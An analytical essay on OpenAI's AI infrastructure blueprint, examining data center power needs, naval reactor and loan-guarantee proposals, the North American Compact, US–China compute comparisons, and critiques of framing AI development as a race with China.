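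A better idea in the same paper is for data centers to use less power at peak times. Utilities build the grid for the few hours a year when demand is highest, so a customer that can cut back during those hours needs fewer new lines and plants. Researchers at Duke University estimated in 2025 that the existing American system could take 76 GW of new demand if the new customers cut their annual consumption by 0.25%. This estimate is the best answer so far to de Vries's question about spare capacity "all the time". OpenAI said it could take training runs offline at short notice. Pausing ChatGPT on a hot afternoon would be harder because people are using it then.

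### Does power limit American AI?

Epoch AI argued in December 2025 that most people overstate the problem of powering AI data centers. Electricity is a small part of a data center's cost, so its owner can pay well above the usual price for gas turbines, solar panels with batteries, or any other power source that is available quickly.

OpenAI's hypothetical 5 GW campus would spend about $3.5 billion a year on electricity and make a projected annual profit of $12 billion. If the electricity bill doubled, the profit would fall to $8.5 billion, but if the company waited a year for cheaper power, it would lose the whole $12 billion.

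The reply is that companies cannot buy equipment that has not been made yet. Lehane wrote that lead times for critical equipment often exceed two years. One company can pay more to get its equipment sooner, but when all of them try, they mostly raise the price, including for utilities that serve households. Companies also cannot always buy the consent of a town that has voted against them.

Epoch AI's argument seems stronger as a forecast of how much power the AI companies will secure. By its own account, OpenAI secured its 10 GW without a Highway Act. The reply better addresses the cost to others, because a shortage that OpenAI can afford to buy its way out of may still be expensive for everyone connected to the same grid.

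### Reactors from the Navy

The blueprint's nuclear proposal starts from the claim that the US Navy operates "about 100 Small Modular Reactors" on its submarines. The number is roughly right if it includes the aircraft carriers, which have two reactors each. The label is misleading, because naval reactors resemble civilian small modular reactors (SMRs) in little except size. A submarine reactor has to fit inside a hull, survive the shock of an explosion, and run quietly for decades without refueling, while a civilian SMR has to produce electricity at a price customers will accept.

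The biggest difference is the fuel. To meet that last requirement, the Navy uses uranium enriched to more than 90%, which is suitable for weapons. Standard civilian reactors use uranium enriched to less than 5%, and some newer designs use up to 20%. A company running a naval reactor beside a data center would have to guard weapons-usable uranium. The United States has also spent decades persuading other countries to remove such fuel from civilian reactors.

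A joint office of the Navy and the Energy Department approves naval reactor designs, many details of which are classified, while civilian builders need a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission after a largely public review. Civilian SMRs, unlike naval reactors, also have to compete on price, and so far they have struggled to do so. In 2023 a group of western utilities and the developer NuScale canceled a 462-megawatt plant in Idaho after its estimated cost reached $9.3 billion, or about $20,000 per kilowatt.

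OpenAI actually asked for the Navy's "expertise", which is more sensible. Former Navy operators already staff many civilian plants. BWX Technologies, which makes the Navy's reactors, also makes parts for civilian SMRs, and it knows how to build the same design repeatedly, which the American nuclear industry has rarely done. Admiral Hyman Rickover's naval team also set a precedent by overseeing the first full-scale American nuclear power station, which opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in 1957. But the Navy's submarine program is behind schedule and needs the same welders and factories.

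In December 2025 Bloomberg reported that HGP Intelligent Energy had proposed moving two retired naval reactors to Oak Ridge, Tennessee, to supply a data center with about 450 to 520 megawatts. HGP estimated that it would need $1.8 to $2.1 billion, around $4,000 per kilowatt, and planned to ask for a federal loan guarantee. That is a fifth of the Idaho price, but there is little evidence to support the estimate because nobody has yet converted an American warship's reactor to civilian use.

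Reopening closed plants is more practical. Constellation plans to restart its Three Mile Island reactor in 2027 with a $1 billion Energy Department loan made in November 2025. Holtec has a federal loan of up to $1.52 billion for the Palisades plant in Michigan, and NextEra agreed with Google to reopen Duane Arnold in Iowa. Together the three would supply a little over 2 GW, less than half of what one 5 GW campus would need, and few other closed reactors are in good enough condition to reopen. New small modular reactors (SMRs) will take longer. The Tennessee Valley Authority did not apply for a permit to build its first until May 2025. Infrastructure 2.0 still lists SMRs among its priorities, along with fusion and geothermal power, but no longer mentions the Navy.

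### How a backstop lowers the cost of borrowing

Federal loans like the one for Three Mile Island are close to what OpenAI meant by a government backstop. A loan guarantee works similarly. Suppose a developer borrows $1 billion for a power plant and repays it in equal installments over 20 years. If lenders charge 8% because they consider the project risky, the developer pays $102 million a year. If the government guarantees the loan and lenders accept 5%, the developer pays $80 million a year, or 21% less. At a 5% discount rate, the savings over 20 years are worth about $270 million today.

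Taxpayers now carry the risk that made lenders ask for 8%. If the project fails early and the plant sells for half the debt, the government owes the lenders $500 million. The government can charge the developer a fee for taking this risk. If it doesn't, the developer gets a subsidy that nobody had to vote on as spending.

The blueprint's main example of a government backstop is a promise to buy the energy, which reassures lenders because the plant then has a guaranteed customer. If the government agrees to pay $80 per megawatt-hour for the output of a 1 GW reactor and the market price falls to $50, it overpays by nearly $240 million a year. If the market price rises above $80, the government pays less than the market rate. Such a contract doesn't protect anyone from construction overruns, which have been the main problem with American reactors. The two newest, at Vogtle in Georgia, had $12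 billion in federal loan guarantees but still opened seven years late and cost more than twice the original estimate.

The usual objection to government backstops is that the public bears the losses while companies keep the gains. The Energy Department's loan office lost about $500 million on the solar manufacturer Solyndra, which went bankrupt in 2011. It also lent $465 million to Tesla, which repaid the loan early, but taxpayers received only interest, not a share of Tesla's later rise in value. A government can ask for shares in return for its support, though the blueprint doesn't suggest this.

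There is still a reasonable case for government help with power plants. The first company to build a new kind of reactor pays for mistakes that later builders avoid, so private lenders will finance too few first attempts. A plant that loses its AI customer can also sell electricity to someone else for decades. Neither argument works as well for AI chips, which lose much of their value within a few years, so it matters a good deal whether the government is guaranteeing power plants or chips.

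### From power plants to chips

OpenAI moved steadily toward riskier backstops. The written blueprint applies them to energy projects. The day it came out, Lehane told the CSIS audience that the government should commit to buying "the actual compute", which he said the government needed for its own systems. He said this would help attract the $175 billion that, by his account, investors had available for AI infrastructure.

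In Infrastructure 2.0, OpenAI asked for federal loan guarantees so that AI companies could buy American-made chips "at scale". It argued that chip factories need assured buyers before they expand, and compared the idea to past support for shipbuilding and aerospace. It also acknowledged a more direct benefit, "reducing financing costs for AI companies procuring high-cost chips".

Lehane's October 2025 letter called on the White House to set a target of 100 GW of new energy capacity a year, about twice the 51 GW that the country added in 2024. The grants, loans and guarantees in the letter were for manufacturers of goods such as transformers, copper and chip materials. Lehane also wanted Congress to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI servers and data centers. The credit is now 35%, so the owner of a $100 billion campus would receive $35 billion if the full cost qualified, and would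 not have to repay it.

Few people noticed the letter until Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, spoke at a Wall Street Journal event on 5 November. She said the company was looking to banks, private equity and perhaps government to help finance its chips, and described a federal "backstop" as a guarantee that would lower the cost of borrowing and let it borrow more. Her description of how guarantees work was accurate but politically damaging, and within hours she wrote that the word had muddied her point and that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop.

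David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, replied the next day that there would be "no federal bailout for AI". He wrote that the country had at least five major companies developing frontier models, and that if one failed, others would take its place. He added that he didn't think anyone had asked for a bailout, and that the administration wanted to make permitting and power generation easier.

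Altman wrote that OpenAI did not "have or want government guarantees for OpenAI datacenters", and that taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad decisions. He said the only loan guarantees it had discussed were to support chip factories in the United States. This is hard to reconcile with Infrastructure 2.0, whose guarantees would have supported the factories by making it cheaper for their customers to borrow. OpenAI would have been one of the largest customers. Chips are the most expensive part of a data center, so Altman's statement holds only if a guarantee for the chips inside a data center does not count as one for the data center.

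He wrote, however, that it might make sense for governments to build and own AI infrastructure, as long as they also received the gains, and he liked the idea of a national reserve of computing power. Lehane's October letter had already proposed a "Classified Stargate", a set of secure data centers for government use that private capital would help build.

On 26 May 2026 Lehane (2026) raised this with the leaders of both parties in Congress. He asked for "strategic compute", a dedicated supply of chips, data centers, energy and operators that the government could use to run the most advanced models when it needed them. His example was Los Alamos National Laboratory, which could run OpenAI's o3 model for national security research because it already had a suitable supercomputer. He also cited a New York Times report that the White House had approved $9 billion for spy agencies to catch up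 on AI. At the average cost per GPU that OpenAI assumed for its 5 GW campus, $9 billion would pay for about 180,000 GPUs.

This is the easiest version of the idea to defend, because taxpayers would get something they can use even if OpenAI fails. Lehane's comparison with the Strategic Petroleum Reserve is weaker, as he partly conceded. Oil keeps for decades, but the government would have to replace a store of GPUs every few years, at great cost and to the benefit of its suppliers. Lehane named no sum and left the method to Congress and the administration. He also didn't say who would own the machines, so it is unclear whether the public would receive the gains that Altman had said it should.

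## The North American Compact and competition with China

Only the fourth of the blueprint's proposals, the North American Compact for AI, involves other countries. OpenAI based it on an argument about money that it had already made to the government in September and in its letter to the NTIA. The steps are:

1. Infrastructure funds around the world hold about $175 billion that they have yet to invest, and they will invest it somewhere.
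2. It will go either to projects backed by the United States or to projects backed by China. There is "no third option".
3. Whoever builds the infrastructure shapes how people can use AI. Chinese projects, OpenAI wrote, would "limit people's access to AI" and "tighten government control over their lives".
4. The United States and its allies should therefore make their own projects easier to finance and build.

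In his Washington Post article *Who will control the future of AI?*, Altman used "no third option" to describe the choice between democratic and authoritarian AI. By September 2024, OpenAI was applying the phrase to where investment funds put their money, a much narrower question with more possible answers. In the Brunswick Review interview *A Race for the World*, Lehane called the contest for the $175 billion "a zero-sum game".

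### What the compact would do

Under the compact, the countries of the Western Hemisphere would "streamline access to capital, supply chains and talent". OpenAI gave no examples, but this might mean fewer checks on a Canadian pension fund investing in an American data center, or no tariffs on transformers imported from Mexico. At the launch, Lehane told the CSIS audience that the compact would make supply lines more resilient and counter "the autocratic bloc that China is organizing".

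When an Air Force employee asked about immigration, he favored some version of the H-1B, the American visa for skilled workers, that would bring people to regions the technology industry had overlooked. He gave Brunswick Review the hypothetical example of a 1 GW data center in Kansas that would give a quarter of its capacity to the state's universities and come with visas for foreign specialists.

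OpenAI wanted the compact to grow into a global network of allies large enough to compete with China's alliances. Its one example was the Gulf, where the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and its neighbors would host AI data centers. The Gulf states also have a lot of money to invest. OODA Loop's *OpenAI Says US Allies Should Partner on AI to Compete With China* noted that OpenAI's leaders had already sought billions from investors in the Middle East and elsewhere for chips, energy and data centers.

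The proposal looks hastily drafted. It is named after North America but covers the Western Hemisphere, which has 35 independent countries, including Cuba and Venezuela. OpenAI named no member except the US and didn't say whether the compact would be a treaty, which needs a two-thirds Senate vote, or something looser. The United States, Canada and Mexico already have a trade agreement, the USMCA, that removes most tariffs between them and makes it easier for many professionals to get work visas. OpenAI did not explain what the compact would add. The compact's Gulf partner would be "a Gulf Cooperation Council", although six Gulf monarchies founded an organization of that name in 1981.

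The choice of region is a bigger problem. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, South Korea makes most of their memory, and a Dutch company makes the machines that print the finest circuits. OpenAI warned in Infrastructure 2.0 that the US and its allies depend on East Asia for advanced chips. America's neighbors can usefully offer copper, hydroelectric power, electrical equipment and factories that assemble servers, but an alliance meant to rival China in AI would need the chipmakers first.

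### What $175 billion would buy

OpenAI reached the $175 billion figure by adding up the money in infrastructure funds that invest in energy, telecommunications and utilities, according to a footnote in the September report. None of that money had been set aside for AI, and the fund managers could as easily have invested it in other projects abroad, such as a wind farm in Spain or a phone network in Brazil.

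At OpenAI's estimate of $100 billion for 5 GW, the $175 billion in the funds would pay for 8.75 GW. The 50 GW that Lehane said the country needed would cost $1 trillion. Infrastructure funds usually borrow much of a project's cost, so the money could build more. If they put up 30% and borrowed the rest, the $175 billion would support about $580 billion of construction, or 29 GW.

Costs have since risen. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam* (2026) puts the cost of an 857-megawatt site under construction in Texas at $32.5 billion, or nearly $38 billion per gigawatt. That is almost twice OpenAI's estimate, though OpenAI's 5 GW included cooling and Epoch AI's 857 MW may not. At the higher price, $175 billion buys less than 5 GW. OpenAI has agreed to lease twice that capacity in a single deal, for a 10 GW campus described in Deutscher's *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s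 SB Energy* (2026).

Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together spent about $400 billion on capital investments in 2025, mostly for data centers, and early in 2026 they planned to spend roughly $650 billion that year. They funded this largely from revenue and borrowing. The money that OpenAI said two political systems were competing for would have covered about three months of the four companies' planned spending for 2026.

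### Whether there were only two choices

Fund managers had many places to invest, but China was often not an option. About two weeks before OpenAI published the blueprint, the US Treasury finalized rules that ban or restrict American investment in certain Chinese AI and chip companies.

Governments choosing a supplier face something closer to the choice OpenAI described. In its September report, OpenAI cited a count by the research organization RAND of 155 AI projects in 64 countries that China supported between 2000 and 2017 through its Digital Silk Road program. That is weak evidence about today's data centers, since the count ends five years before ChatGPT. The UAE is a better example. It agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's American sites in return for access to Nvidia's AI chips, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center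 plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). The $175 billion had little to do with the UAE's having to choose, which it did because Washington controls the export of chips that everyone wants.

China has had few chips to offer such countries. In September, Shilov (2026) reported in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that Huawei, China's leading AI chip developer, had shelved plans to sell AI chips worldwide because it could not meet demand at home. American policy could change that. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimated that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028. China could then build data centers abroad that compete with American ones.

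The third step, from infrastructure to the way people use AI, is also weaker than it looks. Chinese companies publish many of their best models for anyone to download, so a Brazilian company can run a Chinese model on American chips in its own building. A government can also use AI in an American-built data center to watch its citizens.

### Electricity and chips

On energy, which OpenAI put "above all", China is far ahead, but estimates of computing capacity favor the United States. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, counted data centers of all kinds in both countries. For Epoch AI, Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, compared the main chip designers, and Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, compared one of China's largest AI data centers with the largest in the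 world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Together with OpenAI's figures for electricity, their estimates are:

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| New power capacity, 2024 | 51 GW | 429 GW |
| Share of world growth in electricity, 2024 | 12% | over 50% |
| Data center capacity, end of 2026 | 56 GW | over 24 GW |
| AI chips in 2026 (Nvidia and Huawei) | about 6 million | 1.5 million |
| Compute of those chips (Huawei = 1) | about 25 | 1 |
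| Compute of a leading site (Horinger = 1) | about 14 | 1 |

The first row exaggerates China's advantage in electricity because most of its new capacity was solar and wind. Measured by share of growth in electricity, the advantage is about four to one instead of eight to one.

Epoch AI's researchers studied satellite photographs of the Horinger site in Inner Mongolia. They estimated how much heat the cooling units on and around the buildings could remove, and from that how much power the computers inside could draw. Four buildings with a combined capacity of 286 megawatts appeared to house AI chips, and three of them were running. Using Huawei's chip sales, the researchers calculated that the site's working chips had the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100s, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. Even the top of that range is about an eighth of Colossus 2's computing power.

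The planned Texas site at Milam would have three times the power capacity of Horinger's four AI buildings but about thirty times the computing power of the three that are running. Part of that difference is timing, since Milam will use newer chips. The rest comes from American export controls, which keep China from buying the machines needed to make the most advanced chips. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to stay about four years behind Nvidia until 2030.

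Cheap electricity helps China make up for weaker chips by letting it run more of them. James (2026), in *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center*, relayed a report that the Chinese company Z.ai had finished a data center of that size using only domestic chips and had switched part of it on. If China learns to make good chips in large numbers, its power plants will matter much more. Until then, "energy above all" is better as advice for the United States, which has the chips but struggles to connect them to power, than as a description of which country is ahead.

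The United States has a very large advantage over China in compute but a fairly small lead in models. Around the start of 2025, Lehane put that lead at between six months and three years. According to *US vs China*, an anonymous collection of statistics, Stanford's AI Index for 2026 found a gap of only 2.7 percentage points between the top American and Chinese models, down from at least 17.5 in early 2023. Everlyn and colleagues place China "at the frontier" of model development. Some of China's progress may come from distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Test scores may also miss differences that users notice. The American advantage is clearer in how many people the country can serve, at home and abroad.

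### Deals instead of a compact

No government appears to have taken up the compact, and the Trump administration has made trade with America's neighbors harder. In 2025 it put 25% tariffs on Canadian and Mexican goods that did not qualify under the USMCA, and later raised the Canadian rate to 35%. The Supreme Court struck down these tariffs in February 2026, but its ruling did not cover separate duties on steel and aluminum, which make power lines and transformers more expensive. In September 2025 the administration also introduced a $100,000 fee for many new visas under the H-1B program, which Lehane had hoped to build on.

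The US government sought partners for AI supply chains mainly across the Pacific. In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, a declaration on cooperation from minerals to chips, with Japan, South Korea and other partners. Qatar and the UAE joined the next month. Pax Silica resembles the "global network of US allies and partners" that OpenAI had imagined as a later stage, but it did not begin with the Western Hemisphere, and neither Canada nor Mexico was among the first signatories.

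OpenAI had meanwhile started making its own agreements. In May 2025 it announced OpenAI for Countries, aiming for ten projects in the first phase (OpenAI, 2025). A partner country gets a data center on its own soil, a version of ChatGPT adapted to its language and public services, and a fund for local startups. In return it invests in the wider Stargate program. OpenAI works "in coordination with the US government", but each deal is between the company and one country. One of the program's principles is to keep the world's most advanced AI infrastructure in America, so partners can expect good data centers, though not the most advanced. By September 2025, Infrastructure 2.0 proposed a "Strategic Infrastructure Alliance" through this program and did not mention the compact.

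The first partner was the UAE. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* described a 1 GW data center in Abu Dhabi, with the first 200 MW due in 2026. In late October, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) still gave that date. Lee's *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (2026) said Gulf funds were reportedly in talks to join a $20 to $30 billion OpenAI financing round.

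The blueprint's call for safeguards in the Gulf probably referred to theft, but war turned out to be the more immediate danger. In March 2026 Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and in April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target. According to The Straits Times, officials are now likely to spread most of the planned 5 GW campus over several sites and are considering air defenses and underground buildings. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said work was progressing as planned.

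Argentina is the closest OpenAI has come to the compact's original region. In October 2025, OpenAI signed a letter of intent with Sur Energy for a data center of up to 500 megawatts that would cost up to $25 billion, according to Dunya News' *OpenAI, Sur Energy weigh $25 billion Argentina data center project*. OpenAI would buy the computing power, and investment funds would pay for construction. Buenos Aires Times (2026) found in May that Sur Energy had posted nothing on its LinkedIn page for more than six months. Perfil's opinion article *Argentinos* (2026) asked how much of the $25 billion would stay in the country and pointed out that more than a hundred American communities had turned such projects away. Investors are still interested in Patagonia's cool climate, wind and gas, according to The Star's *Tech companies look to Argentina’s windswept Patagonia to build massive data centers*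 (2026).

### Who counts as democratic

When OpenAI launched the program, it defined democratic AI with three examples: people can choose how they use AI, governments do not use it to amass control, and companies compete in a free market. Two weeks later, it signed the program's first agreement with the UAE, a federation of hereditary monarchies that bans political parties. The UAE president's brother, who is also the country's national security adviser, controls G42.

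OpenAI could answer that its terms are about how a country uses AI and that engagement gives it some influence. But Maginative's *OpenAI Launches Global Initiative to Spread 'Democratic AI' Infrastructure* noted that the company had used a much looser standard in its advice to the White House on export controls, counting "the entire world" except China and its few allies as democratically aligned. "Democratic" in that sense means little more than "not on China's side". There may be good strategic reasons to build data centers with such partners, but by using the word, OpenAI promises their citizens more than the agreements can guarantee.

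### The dispute over the race

Critics also object to describing AI as a race. If each side expects the other to press ahead, each has a reason to cut its safety testing short, and doing so confirms the other's fears. OpenAI made this point itself in its 2018 Charter, which warned of late-stage AGI development becoming "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions." The Charter promised that if another project that shared OpenAI's values and took safety seriously came close to AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and help. The Charter did not discuss China, and faster permits for power lines don't require anyone to skip a safety test. But the blueprint uses the race as a reason for speed without mentioning the danger OpenAI had warned about.

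Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers want to put AI to use and are not trying to achieve AGI (Chan (2026), in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*). Some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, say they are aiming for AGI, so his point applies better to the government than to industry. If he is right, Americans who hurry toward AGI because they expect Beijing to get there first may be creating much of the race themselves.

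The best defense of the framing is in Altman's original article. He argued that other countries want access to American AI, so the United States could bring them into a coalition with common rules. He suggested a fund to help countries that accepted those rules build up their computing capacity, and an international body that might resemble the International Atomic Energy Agency. A lead can also leave time for safety work, because a developer a year ahead can devote some months to it without being overtaken. On this view, slowing down unilaterally would leave the decisions to governments that care less about safety or freedom.

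That defense holds only if the leader uses some of its lead for safety. GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* described an undertone in Altman's article that Washington should trust the industry to regulate itself. But Altman also called for engaging with China and maintaining "an ongoing dialogue" about norms for AI. When OpenAI turned the article into an infrastructure plan four months later, it left out the call for dialogue but kept the warning that there was no third option.
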